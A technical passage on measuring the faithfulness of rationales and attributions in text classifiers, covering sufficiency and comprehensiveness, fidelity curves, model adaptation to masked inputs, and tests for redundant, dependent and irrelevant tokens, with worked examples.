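Comprehensiveness may also be lower because the adapted models really depend less on any one set of words. Training often with missing words encourages a model to use backup evidence. The comparison does not show how much of the change comes from this reduced dependence and how much from removing a distortion.

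Madsen and colleagues trained over a wider range of masking rates. They left half of each batch complete and masked the other half, choosing a rate between 0% and 100% separately for each text. This suits a sufficiency curve better because the training includes nearly empty texts as well as nearly full ones. It also makes p(empty) depend on the data instead of chance, because a model that has to predict labels from masks alone does best by learning how common each class is.

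They tested this procedure on 16 datasets with two sizes of RoBERTa. Accuracy on complete texts did not fall, and performance on fully masked texts rose to about the level expected from always choosing the most common class. Training took about twice as many passes through the data. The larger model was sometimes unstable on two artificial question-answering datasets, in up to three of five training runs.

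Training with random gaps does not guarantee that a model can handle a text from which a highlight has removed all the best evidence. Madsen and colleagues therefore tested whether the network's internal values on such texts differed from its values on randomly masked validation texts. Only the adapted models passed this test consistently. They still failed on a few datasets when every token was masked, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the small number of fully masked texts in the reference data. Passing means only that the test found no difference, not that the inputs are proven to be familiar.

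Adaptation can also make human rationales look too good. When Carton and colleagues trained BERT on both full texts and human rationales in their 2021 study, deletion and masking gave nearly identical results. But accuracy on E-SNLI rationales rose to almost 100%, probably because of label leakage, since the model could learn the label from which words people had highlighted, regardless of what those words meant. Carton and colleagues suggest that unadapted models underestimate the value of rationales, adapted ones may overestimate it, and the true value lies in between. Random gaps avoid this leak because they don't depend on the label.

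An adapted model differs from the original, so if a company has already deployed an unadapted classifier, a curve drawn with an adapted copy may not describe the deployed one. Madsen and colleagues recommend deploying the adapted model itself, which avoids the mismatch but requires planning for explanations before release.

### Limiting how much the test removes

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, combine a smaller adaptation of the model with a test that removes less of the input. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with up to 10% of their elements removed at random. To test a highlight, they remove a random half of it, but never more than 10% of the whole input, and average the change in accuracy over 50 random draws. They test the unhighlighted part separately under the same limit.

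For a text of 200 tokens, each draw can remove at most 20. It removes 15 tokens from a highlight of 30, and 20 instead of 50 from a highlight of 100. F-Fidelity needs only one fine-tuned copy of the model, whereas ROAR trains a new model for each attribution method. Comparing two methods on a set of small images took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR.

To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from an established method and added increasing amounts of random noise. More noise should make an explanation worse, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. For one image classifier and the attribution method GradCAM, removing the highlighted pixels without adaptation ranked the explanations almost backwards. Its correlation with the noise level was 0.81, where −1 is perfect, while F-Fidelity's was −0.60. On SST-2, removal without adaptation was already nearly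 perfect, with −1.00 for an LSTM and −0.94 for a Transformer (the type of network that BERT and RoBERTa use).

The accuracy of the same models on randomly thinned inputs shows why adaptation helped more with images:

| Model and data | Training | Nothing removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, images | Original | 73.2% | 56.7% | 41.8% |
| ResNet, images | Fine-tuned | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
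| Transformer, SST-2 | Original | 80.9% | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| Transformer, SST-2 | Fine-tuned | 80.7% | 81.1% | 78.9% |
| LSTM, SST-2 | Original | 82.5% | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| LSTM, SST-2 | Fine-tuned | 82.7% | 80.2% | 79.2% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that text models are naturally robust and that simpler scores are preferable for them. The table supports this for the LSTM, but less clearly for the Transformer, which lost 7.6 points when 10% of the tokens were missing. The fine-tuned copy lost only 1.8, so most of the evidence remained in the text but the original model could not use it. The table also stops at 10%, while a sufficiency curve usually starts with most of the text removed.

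The limit on removal makes redundancy harder to find. In the thirteen-word film review, a 10% limit means only one word can be removed at a time, which isn't enough to tell the duplicates "dull" and "tedious" from the irrelevant "Tuesday". In longer texts, removing a tenth of the unhighlighted words doesn't show whether the highlight would be enough on its own. F-Fidelity is a reasonable way to rank attribution methods, but it can't replace a fidelity curve.

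### Equal amounts of text in decoder-only models

Most of this work concerns models such as BERT, which have a mask token. Decoder-only language models, such as Llama and Mistral, generate text one token at a time and usually have no mask token. Madsen and colleagues say their method does not immediately apply to these models.

For these models, researchers have used a softer kind of removal. An attribution method gives each token a score between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability of keeping that token. The test replaces the internal representations of the other tokens with zeros and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test favors methods with high average scores, because they keep more of the text.

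On IMDb film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and came second among eight methods on the sufficiency measure. Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time to measure its effect, kept 8 words on average and came last.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.04 keep 1.14 of four tokens on average. Their square roots, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, keep 1.8 on average and rank the tokens in the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and use the area under the resulting curve as the final score.

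With this control, random scores fell to last place on IMDb sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral. Attention and Value Zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two, ahead of Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which had been first. Averaging over many shares instead of using one could explain part of the shift, but the differences in retained text were so large that the original ranking had little meaning.

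Inputs with equal amounts of text can still be unfamiliar to the model, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered representations may differ from natural text. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the tokens. Huang and Chan suggest that the models may need more context or that the methods may rank the top tokens in the wrong order. Unfamiliar inputs could be a third reason, since a model may respond erratically to mostly blank text whichever tokens remain.

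They also repeated the test with each model's attention pattern frozen as it was for the full text, so that the remaining tokens could not interact in new ways. For one of the two models, Value Zeroing's rank on IMDb sufficiency fell from the top two to last.

### Checks before drawing a curve

Random rationales show how much of a score comes simply from removing words. They should have the same number of tokens as the real rationale, and preferably the same number of passages, because removing scattered words leaves a stranger text than removing whole phrases. If removing random words lowers the confidence almost as much as removing the highlighted ones, we learn little about the highlight from its comprehensiveness score. Madsen and colleagues found such a case on SST-2, where masking the top words from a version of the input-times-gradient method did less damage than masking random words.

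It also helps to run the test with two removal methods, such as deletion and masking, which disturb a text in different ways. If the curve is flat with one method and steep with the other, its shape isn't good evidence of redundancy. Agreement between the two curves is more reassuring, though both methods could still push the model towards the same default class.

The last check is to measure the model's accuracy on texts with tokens removed at random. Zheng and colleagues propose this check for deciding whether a model needs adaptation, but their 5% and 10% steps are too small for a sufficiency curve. The experimenter should remove as many tokens as the curve will, down to the empty input, where accuracy should be no worse than always choosing the most common class. Some loss of accuracy is normal because random removal also removes evidence. Running an adapted copy of the model on the same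 shortened texts gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss was avoidable.

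## Drawing a fidelity curve and reading its shape

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a rationale as a whole. A fidelity curve shows the results of repeating both tests as words are randomly removed from the rationale. Carton and colleagues expected the speed at which the scores fall to reveal unnecessary words.

For one text and its rationale, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the full text and on an empty input. Record the predicted class and its probability in both cases.
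2. Set the removal rate to 0, then 0.05, then 0.10, and so on up to 1.
3. At each rate, pick that share of the rationale's tokens at random and change their ones in the mask to zeros.
4. Run the model on the tokens that still have a one, and compute normalised sufficiency. Run it on all the other tokens, and compute normalised comprehensiveness.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random picks and average the results at each rate.

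The experimenter then averages over all the texts in the dataset and plots each score against the removal rate.

Comprehensiveness falls as tokens are dropped from the rationale, because each dropped token returns to the complement, which is the model's input in the comprehensiveness test. At a rate of 0, the complement lacks all the highlighted evidence. At a rate of 1, it is the full text again, so comprehensiveness is zero. Sufficiency also ends at zero, because the rationale is then empty. Since every curve ends at the same point, only its starting height and path are informative.

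### One draw by hand

Suppose an annotator highlights four words in the film review: "dull", "tedious", "Tuesday" and "clumsy". The hypothetical classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.7 when it sees only these words, and also 0.7 when it sees only the rest of the review, which contains "cheap" and "not funny". The probability is 0.9 for the full review and 0.5 for an empty text, so both normalised scores start at 0.5.

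At a removal rate of 0.5, we remove two of the four words at random. If these are "tedious" and "Tuesday", the rationale becomes "dull" and "clumsy", which still gives a probability of 0.7, so sufficiency stays at 0.5. But the complement now includes "tedious" again, which raises its probability from 0.7 to 0.8. Comprehensiveness therefore falls to (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.4, or 0.25.

There are six ways to drop two words out of four. Sufficiency is 0.5 in two of them and 0.25 in the other four, for an average of 0.33. Comprehensiveness is 0.25 in four and 0 in two, for an average of 0.17. The same calculation for every possible draw gives the whole curve:

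| Words dropped | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal rate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0 |

A straight line from 0.5 to 0 would pass through 0.25 at the halfway point. The sufficiency curve runs above that line and the comprehensiveness curve runs below it. Both curves bend because "dull" and "tedious" share evidence. Either word alone is enough to keep that evidence in the rationale or bring it back to the complement.

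A four-word highlight can't lose 5% of its words, so most of the 21 removal rates need rounding. This affects three of the six datasets, since highlights average 5.0 words in E-SNLI and 6.5 in SST and WikiAttack. Always rounding down keeps all the words of a five-word highlight until the rate reaches 0.2, so the curve starts with a flat stretch that looks like redundancy. Dropping each token independently, with a probability equal to the removal rate, avoids this problem.

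### Four pairs of shapes

Carton and colleagues link each of the four properties of highlighted words to a pair of shapes. The table's last two columns apply their scheme to the word pairs from the film review. They show the average share of the starting score that remains after one of the two words is dropped.

| Property | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Word pair | Sufficiency left | Comprehensiveness left |
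|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Fast drop | Fast drop | clumsy, cheap | 50% | 50% |
| Redundancy | Slow drop | Fast drop | dull, tedious | 100% | 0% |
| Irrelevance | Slow drop | Slow drop | on, Tuesday | Starts at 0 | Starts at 0 |
| Dependency | Fast drop | Slow drop | not, funny | 0% | 100% |

Their reasoning starts from sufficiency. If removing many of the highlighted words doesn't change the model's prediction, those words were either irrelevant or redundant. If removing only a few changes it, those words were either good evidence on their own or part of a combination that only works when complete.

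Comprehensiveness is supposed to distinguish the two cases. With brevity or redundancy, it falls quickly, because a word that is good evidence by itself restores the prediction as soon as it returns to the complement. With dependency, it stays high for longer, because a piece of a combination restores nothing until the other pieces return too. Carton and colleagues also expect a slow drop with irrelevance, because irrelevant words never restore anything.

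The word pairs match the table for redundancy and dependency. The pair "on" and "Tuesday" contributes nothing to the score, so irrelevance only makes sense for a highlight that mixes useless words with useful ones. Mathematically, the average curve can't distinguish such a highlight from a short one.

Carton and colleagues give no threshold for "slow" and "fast". One simple measure is the removal rate at which a curve has lost half its starting height. For a straight line, that rate is 50%. In the four-word example, it is about 64% for sufficiency and about 36% for comprehensiveness.

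### What to report with a curve

The first choice is the number of random draws, because the 2020 paper mentions only "several trials" at each rate. With ten draws at each rate, one text requires 384 runs of the model: 380 for the nineteen rates between 0 and 1, and four for the intact rationale, its complement, the full text and the empty input. For a dataset average, more texts help more than more draws, since random variation between draws also averages out across texts. A curve for a single text needs many draws. In the four-word example, one draw at the halfway point gives either 0.25 or 0.5, when the true average is 0.33.

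The spread between texts matters even more, because an average can have a shape that no individual text has. Suppose the highlights in half of the texts work like "dull, tedious" and those in the other half work like "not, funny". After one word is dropped, sufficiency is at 100% of its starting value in the redundant half and 0% in the dependent half, so it averages 50%. Comprehensiveness also averages 50%, so the dataset appears to consist of brief highlights, but it contains none.

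Real datasets contain such opposites. In a 2021 study, Carton and colleagues dropped random words from MultiRC's human rationales and tracked BERT's accuracy. They split the rationales into the 74% from which BERT had originally predicted the right answer and the 26% from which it had predicted a wrong one. As they removed words, accuracy fell in the larger group and rose in the smaller one. Some of this is inevitable, because the larger group started at 100% accuracy and the smaller at 0%. But BERT had answered 27% of the smaller group correctly from the full text, so in those cases seeing only the highlight caused the error.

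Scores for single inputs can also be unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested scores that delete pixels in order of importance. They ranked several attribution methods separately on each image and checked whether the rankings agreed across images. The rankings could be statistically unreliable, and the choice between average-coloured and random replacement pixels could change the measured quality considerably. The study used one network and one set of small images, so the size of the problem for text is unknown, but researchers should be cautious about describing a single highlight by its curve.

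Each class needs its own pair of curves. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) ran removal tests with two types of network on four time series datasets. The tests often worked well for some classes and hardly at all for others, and the removal methods with the best average results often had the largest differences between classes. Baer and colleagues suspect that networks associate the replacement value, such as zero, with a particular class. Removing evidence for that class would then strengthen the prediction instead of weakening it.

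They give the example of two classes that score 1 and 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average of 0.5 looks respectable, although the test failed completely for one class. They therefore subtract half of the difference between the classes from this average, which lowers the score to 0. For a fidelity curve, plotting the classes separately is simpler. WikiAttack's unhighlighted harmless comments, for example, have flat curves at zero. Averaging them with the attacking comments lowers the whole curve and adds no information about the highlighted insults.

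Starting height needs reporting because a curve that starts low has little room to fall. If two comprehensiveness curves fall in straight lines to zero, one from 0.8 and the other from 0.1, then halfway along the higher curve has lost 0.4 and the lower one only 0.05. On the same axes, the lower curve seems to fall more slowly. Dividing each curve by its own starting height makes the two identical. This correction becomes unstable when the starting height is close to zero, as normalising does when the null difference is small.

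A low start can be informative, because comprehensiveness starts near zero when the complement contains a duplicate of the highlighted evidence, such as a second insult left out of the highlight.

Clipping causes the opposite problem at the top of the scale. Kamp and colleagues found that BERT tended to be less confident when it saw only the human rationale than when it saw the full text, while ModernBERT, a newer network of similar size, tended to be more confident. Without clipping, normalised sufficiency would then exceed 1. If it started at 1.2 and fell in a straight line to 0, the clipped curve would stay at 1 until a sixth of the words had been removed, and a reader would mistake the flat stretch for redundancy. Plotting the unclipped curve as well would show the decline.

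### Results on six datasets

Carton and colleagues used RoBERTa to draw the curves for human rationales. The first two columns of results below are their summary of the shapes. The third applies their scheme to those shapes, and the last gives the interpretation in their text.

| Dataset | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Property by the scheme | Interpretation in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
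| WikiAttack | Slow | Fast | Redundancy | Redundancy |
| SST | Slow | Fast | Redundancy | Redundancy |
| Movie | Slow | Fast | Redundancy | Redundancy, the clearest case |
| MultiRC | Fast | Fast, then slow | Brevity, then dependency | Dependency |
| FEVER | Fast | Fast | Brevity | Irrelevance |
| E-SNLI | Fast | Slow | Dependency | Dependency |

The redundancy in the first three datasets makes sense. A reviewer who dislikes a film usually says so repeatedly, and a Movie highlight contains 82 words on average, spread over several passages. In the 2021 study, Carton and colleagues also expect sentiment highlights to be redundant, because sentiment is often scattered through a text. SST shows the same pair of shapes. It is a stronger test of this idea than Movie because its texts are short snippets.

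Dependency in E-SNLI is equally plausible, because a word such as "sits" is evidence of a contradiction only when the model's input also includes "laying". Carton and colleagues suggest that MultiRC's comprehensiveness drops slowly because its highlighted sentences depend on one another. They describe the drop as mostly slow in their text but as starting fast in their summary, so the evidence for dependency is weaker in MultiRC than in E-SNLI.

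For MultiRC and FEVER, part of the dependency may come from how the researchers defined the rationale. According to the 2021 study, human rationales in both datasets always include the question or claim as well as the evidence. Removing the rationale therefore removes the question or claim too, leaving the model with only the rest of the passage. This would raise comprehensiveness at the start, however good or bad the highlighted evidence is. It would also create a dependency between the question or claim and the passage, which is little evidence of whether the highlighted sentences depend on one another. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the question or claim in every input and deleting words only from the passage.

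Random deletion also breaks up the whole sentences highlighted in these two datasets, so broken grammar could cause some of the fast drop in sufficiency. It can't explain the E-SNLI result, because the highlights there are already scattered words.

The 2021 study provides a rough comparison, using BERT's accuracy instead of its confidence. On MultiRC, the human rationales gave better accuracy than the full text until about 40% of their words were removed. For FEVER and E-SNLI, Carton and colleagues report that the model needed more than 90% of the words. But in those datasets, even the intact rationales gave lower accuracy than the full text (89.4% against 90.2% for FEVER, and 73.9% against 89.7% for E-SNLI). The 90% figure therefore mostly reflects where the curves start, and is poor evidence about their shape or about how few of the highlighted words are superfluous.

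### The contradiction over FEVER

In Carton and colleagues' scheme, FEVER's two fast drops indicate brevity, while irrelevance requires two slow drops. Yet they write that FEVER's fast comprehensiveness drop indicates irrelevance, one sentence after writing that its fast sufficiency drop implies fewer irrelevant or redundant tokens. A few lines later, they give a third interpretation, describing all three datasets that pair a text with a question or claim, including FEVER, as having a high degree of dependency.

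Nobody seems to have corrected this. The October 2020 preprint by Carton and colleagues has the same wording and summary of shapes as the version published that November, and the ACL Anthology, which hosts the published paper, lists no correction.

The word "irrelevance" is probably a slip, because the explanation that follows it in the paper is about dependency, not irrelevant words: MultiRC's highlights combine several sentences, while FEVER's are single unbroken stretches, so FEVER's should depend less on one another. That argument works if FEVER's curve shapes indicate brevity.

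However, FEVER highlights are unlikely to be brief. They average 54 words, and few claims need that many. One of the paper's examples is the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The sentence in the passage that gives the date also names the record label, which is irrelevant to the claim. Highlights made of whole sentences almost certainly include irrelevant words, even if these curves provide no evidence of them.

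Both curves could also drop quickly if the unhighlighted part of the passage contains other evidence for or against the claim. Once enough words of the claim have returned to the complement, the model could judge the claim from that evidence, and comprehensiveness would fall quickly. Sufficiency would also fall quickly, because the shrinking rationale loses words from both the claim and the highlighted evidence. Keeping the claim in place during the test would show whether this happened.

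### How far six datasets reach

The most general result is that sufficiency drops slowly on the three datasets with a single text and quickly on the three that pair a text with a question, claim or second sentence. The split has no exceptions, but six datasets are only modest evidence. Three datasets picked at random from the six would be the three single-text ones one time in twenty.

The two groups also differ in other ways. Carton and colleagues say they can't tell whether the type of task, the instructions to annotators or the peculiarities of each dataset explain the results. They mention WikiAttack and E-SNLI, where the amount of highlighting depends on the class, as likely special cases. All six pairs of curves come from one type of model, and human highlights that are redundant for RoBERTa may not be for a network that responds differently to shortened texts.

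More datasets would help most if they separated factors that now occur together. Word-level highlights for MultiRC's questions, for example, would show whether its fast sufficiency drop comes from the task or from breaking up whole sentences.

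## Why the average curve misses irrelevant tokens, and which tests find them

In Carton and colleagues' scheme for reading fidelity curves, irrelevant words make both sufficiency and comprehensiveness drop slowly. None of their six datasets shows this pattern, although FEVER's long highlights almost certainly contain irrelevant words. A small model of a highlight explains why. The derivation follows from the definitions of the two scores and is not a published result.

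Suppose all the evidence is in the highlight. The complement then has a value of 0, the full text has a value of 1, and both scores start at 1. The experimenter drops each highlighted token independently with probability r. Sufficiency is the value of the tokens that stay in the highlight, and comprehensiveness is 1 minus the value of the tokens that leave it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every value be either 0 or 1, and consider three kinds of highlight:

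- **Interchangeable tokens.** Any one of k tokens is enough. The highlight loses its value only if all k leave, so average sufficiency is 1 − r^k. Comprehensiveness stays at 1 only if none leave, so its average is (1 − r)^k.
- **Jointly required tokens.** The model needs all k tokens. The highlight keeps its value only if all of them stay, so sufficiency is (1 − r)^k. The complement gains value only if all of them leave, so comprehensiveness is 1 − r^k.
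- **One decisive token among irrelevant ones.** Only the decisive token matters, and it stays with probability 1 − r. Both scores are therefore 1 − r.

With three interchangeable or jointly required tokens, the averages are:

| Highlight | Sufficiency, r = 0.25 | Sufficiency, r = 0.5 | Comprehensiveness, r = 0.25 | Comprehensiveness, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three interchangeable tokens | 0.984 | 0.875 | 0.422 | 0.125 |
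| Three jointly required tokens | 0.422 | 0.125 | 0.984 | 0.875 |
| One decisive token, any number of irrelevant ones | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

The model matches the published scheme on redundancy and dependency, but not on irrelevance. Adding irrelevant tokens to any highlight doesn't change the chance that each useful token stays, so it doesn't change either curve. For example, a decisive token gives two straight lines whether the annotator highlighted it alone or with a hundred irrelevant tokens.

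Padding does have a small effect if the experimenter drops an exact share of the tokens instead of dropping each one independently, but it makes the sufficiency curve drop faster, while the scheme predicts a slower drop. If the highlight is just "dull" and "tedious", dropping half of it always leaves one of them, and sufficiency stays at 100% of its starting value. With two irrelevant words added, one draw in six removes both useful words, and average sufficiency falls to 83%. With very many irrelevant words, it approaches 75%.

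### Two curves with the same information

Let s(q) be the average value of a random part of the highlight that includes each token with probability q. At removal rate r, each token stays in the highlight with probability 1 − r, so sufficiency is s(1 − r). Each token joins the complement with probability r, so comprehensiveness is 1 − s(r). But s(r) is also the sufficiency at a removal rate of 1 − r. Therefore:

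> average comprehensiveness at r = 1 − average sufficiency at 1 − r

For three interchangeable tokens, sufficiency at a removal rate of 0.75 is 0.578, so comprehensiveness at 0.25 is 0.422, as in the table.

Rotating one curve by half a turn around the centre of the plot gives the other, so the second curve adds no information. The areas under the two curves add up to 1. If a curve is "slow" when it has more area under it than the straight line, the two curves can't both be slow. They can't both be fast either, which rules out the pair of shapes that the scheme assigns to brevity.

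The identity also holds when the complement has its own evidence, as long as that evidence simply adds to the highlight's. The starting height then replaces the 1. In the earlier example with four highlighted words, both scores started at 0.5, and comprehensiveness after one dropped word was 0.31, which is 0.5 minus the sufficiency after three dropped words (0.19).

The function s comes from game theory, where Guillermo Owen described in 1972 the expected value of a group whose members each join with a given probability. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) use Owen's function to score a model's input features in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The slope of s at q is a sum with one term for each token, which is the average change from adding that token when every other token is present with probability q. Irrelevant tokens contribute zeros to this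 sum, so the average curve doesn't reveal how many there are. A test for irrelevance therefore has to examine the tokens separately.

### When the rest of the text matters

The identity fails when the highlight and the complement interact, such as when the complement contains a duplicate. Two other kinds of interaction produce the pairs of shapes that the small model rules out.

Suppose a review contains three complaints, which are highlighted, and two compliments, which are not. The classifier predicts "negative" when complaints outnumber compliments. Without the compliments, any one complaint is enough, so sufficiency is 1 − r³. The complement contains both compliments, so all three complaints must be restored before the classifier predicts "negative", and comprehensiveness is also 1 − r³. Both curves drop slowly and are still at 0.875 halfway along. Under the scheme, these highlights would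 be classed as irrelevant, but every highlighted word is a complaint that affects the prediction. Comprehensiveness drops slowly because the complement contains counter-evidence.

Suppose the classifier predicts "negative" when it sees at least three complaints, and the review contains five, of which the annotator highlighted three. The highlight needs all three of its complaints, while the complement has two and needs one more. Both scores are (1 − r)³ and fall to 0.125 halfway. Under the scheme, this would count as brevity, although the highlight depends on context once it loses one complaint. Evidence outside the highlight could also explain FEVER's two fast drops.

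An experimenter can check for such interactions by adding comprehensiveness at r to sufficiency at 1 − r. If the highlight and the complement don't interact, the sum is the same at every r, even when averaged over many texts. At the halfway point, the sum rises from 1 to 1.75 in the review with compliments and falls from 1 to 0.25 in the review with five complaints. Clipping can make the sum vary even without interactions, so the check needs unclipped scores. A model's erratic response to shortened texts can have the same effect.

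Kamp and colleagues tested whether rationales with good sufficiency scores consist of tokens that a model can easily identify, and whether such rationales improve classification. They found support for neither idea and concluded that sufficiency reflects how the complement, the text outside the rationale, affects the prediction.

### Plotting the number of words

Padding is visible when the horizontal axis shows the number of dropped words instead of their share. For example, suppose two highlights each contain one decisive word, but one highlight is ten words long and the other is forty. After five words are dropped, average sufficiency is 0.5 for the short highlight and 0.875 for the long one. The two curves are identical when plotted against the share of words dropped.

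A slow drop per word doesn't prove padding, however. If each of forty words contributes a fortieth of the evidence, sufficiency is also 0.875 after five dropped words. The comparison is most useful when two highlights of the same text, such as those from two annotators, have about the same starting scores. If the longer highlight loses less per word, it probably contains more irrelevant or redundant words, but the comparison doesn't identify them.

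### Removing and showing single tokens

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts 26 explanation methods into one framework, describes two simple scores for an input feature. One is the change in the model's output when the feature is removed from the full input, and the other is the change when it is added to an empty input. Together, the two scores can be used to sort the words in a highlight.

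Suppose the annotator of the film review highlighted "dull", "tedious", "Tuesday", "clumsy", "not" and "funny". Suppose also that the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.8 for these six words and 0.5 for an empty text.

| Word | Highlight without the word | Word alone | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| clumsy | 0.7 | 0.6 | Useful by itself and not duplicated |
| dull, tedious | 0.8 | 0.6 | Redundant |
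| not, funny | 0.7 | 0.5 | Dependent |
| Tuesday | 0.8 | 0.5 | Apparently irrelevant |

To find duplicates outside the highlight, the experimenter also has to remove each word from the full review.

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of dependency from hate speech detection. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be fairly necessary for the prediction, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. But it should not be sufficient, because just mentioning women isn't hateful. A single importance score would not separate necessity from sufficiency.

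*The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* describes a similar distinction that John and colleagues made in 1994 in work on feature selection. They called a feature strongly relevant if it affects the probability of an outcome even when all other features are known. A weakly relevant feature affects that probability only when some smaller set of the other features is known. Adding an exact copy of a strongly relevant feature makes both versions only weakly relevant. An irrelevant feature has no effect whichever other features are known, which is a much stricter condition than having no effect in the two single-token tests.

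The advantage of the single-token tests is that they need few runs of the model. For a highlight of 54 words, the average in FEVER, they take 110 runs, two for each word plus one for the whole highlight and one for the empty input. Testing every combination of the words would take about 18 quadrillion runs.

### Relevant tokens that fail both tests

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier with four binary features. It outputs 1 if at least two of the first three features are 1, and the fourth has no effect. Suppose all four features start at 1, and setting a feature to 0 counts as removing it. Removing any one feature leaves the output at 1, and showing any one alone gives 0. All four therefore look irrelevant in the single-token tests, although three of them determine the output.

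The average curves don't resolve this, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both 1 − 3r² + 2r³ with or without the fourth feature. Both are 0.844 when r is 0.25, fall to 0.5 at the halfway point, and then stay below the straight line. A reader who looked only at the first half would see two slow drops and conclude that the highlight contained many irrelevant tokens.

Combining the two single-token results into one score doesn't help either. FESP, a comparison method in Liu and colleagues' work that takes little compute, combines the value of a feature alone with the value of the input without it. For this classifier, it gives every feature 0.25, including the irrelevant one. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features, gives one third to each of the three relevant features and 0 to the irrelevant one.

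The Shapley value gives half the credit to each of two interchangeable tokens, and does the same for two jointly required tokens. It can therefore separate irrelevant tokens from both groups, but the single-token tests are still needed to tell redundancy from dependency.

### Sampling larger combinations

Beyond the single-token tests, an experimenter can check whether a token is irrelevant by running the model on random subsets of the other tokens, with and without that token. In the two-out-of-three vote, a relevant feature changes the output when exactly one of the other two relevant features is present. If each of the other two is present independently with probability 0.5, this happens in half of the subsets on average, and the chance of missing the effect in ten independent draws is about one in a thousand.

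Other combinations need different subset sizes. If the model needs ten tokens together, each one matters only when the other nine are present. This happens in one subset out of 512 when each token is present with probability 0.5, but in about 39% of subsets when the probability is 0.9. Varying the probability is therefore better than always using subsets of about half the tokens.

Balkır and colleagues sample larger combinations slightly differently. They estimate a word's necessity by replacing groups of words that include it and averaging the changes in the prediction, giving less weight to larger groups. They estimate its sufficiency by replacing groups that exclude it. The replacements come from a language model trained on texts labelled as neutral, so that it is less likely to add new hate speech.

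This can detect relevant words that fail the single-token tests, but irrelevant words can also receive credit when they are grouped with relevant ones. In the two-out-of-three vote, using the same weights and every group once gives a necessity of 0.60 for each relevant feature and 0.33 for the irrelevant one. Comparing the same subset with and without a feature avoids this problem, because the difference for an irrelevant feature is always 0.

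A single change in the output proves that a token is relevant to the model, but proving by testing that a token is irrelevant requires trying every subset of tokens. There may be no quick alternative. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. No known method quickly solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

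Decision trees are easier because there is a fast way to decide whether a feature is relevant. But *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) proves that it is hard to count how many minimal sufficient subsets of a tree's features contain a given feature. It also points out that many features can be relevant, so relevance alone may not be enough to rank them.

For a neural network, calling a word irrelevant therefore usually means that it had no noticeable effect in the subsets tested. The experimenter should report the number of subsets, their sizes and what change counted as noticeable. Removing all the apparently irrelevant words at once also helps. In the two-out-of-three vote, removing all four features changes the output, which shows that some of them matter. Even if removing the whole group changes nothing, its words could be redundant rather than irrelevant, because they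 may have duplicates elsewhere in the highlight.

### Noisy copies and partial credit

The problem with removing one part at a time also affects explanations of language models. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score each part of a prompt by how much information it adds about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. They prove that two exact duplicates both score 0. They consider this an advantage, because repeating an instruction should not make it look more important.

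The drawback of this formula is that it can give no credit to an instruction that determines the output. Suppose two people tell someone to turn left on the way to a café. Sengupta and colleagues, who use this example, say a good explanation should mainly credit the first person and give the second almost nothing, but their formula gives nothing to either if the two statements are exact copies. Adding an exact copy of an important instruction reduces the original's score to 0, so their claim that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged can't be true in general.

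Copies in real data are often inexact, and a model may use several of them. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, tested this with artificial time series. Two of eight input features were equally noisy copies of one signal that determined the target, and the other six were noise. The joint value of the two copies was the increase in the forecaster's squared error when both were removed. Zhao and colleagues measured how much of this value each method credited to the pair, over ten runs:

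| Correlation between the two features | Removing one at a time | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% ± 3 | 104% ± 8 |
| 0.80 | 42% ± 8 | 109% ± 10 |
| 0.20 | 84% ± 32 | 72% ± 47 |

Removing one feature at a time accounted for only half of the joint value of nearly identical features. When the features had little in common, the two methods' results varied too much to tell apart.

The half could arise because the forecaster averages the two copies. If the signal is 1, removing one copy leaves an error of 0.5, or a squared error of 0.25. The two separate removals therefore add up to 0.5, while removing both copies at once gives a squared error of 1. In the film review, by contrast, removing only "dull" or only "tedious" has no effect. A token can therefore be redundant even if removing it has a small effect, and a test that looks only for effects of exactly 0 would miss such tokens.

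One difficulty with Shapley values is that they depend on what counts as one part of the input. The values in the table treat each feature at each point in time as a separate part. When Zhao and colleagues instead treated each feature's whole history as one part, the average credit for the two copies rose to 347% of their joint value, and its division between the copies varied from run to run. They note that removing a whole history can produce an input far from the training data. For text, this dependence is a reason to check whether scoring words and scoring sentences lead to the same conclusion.

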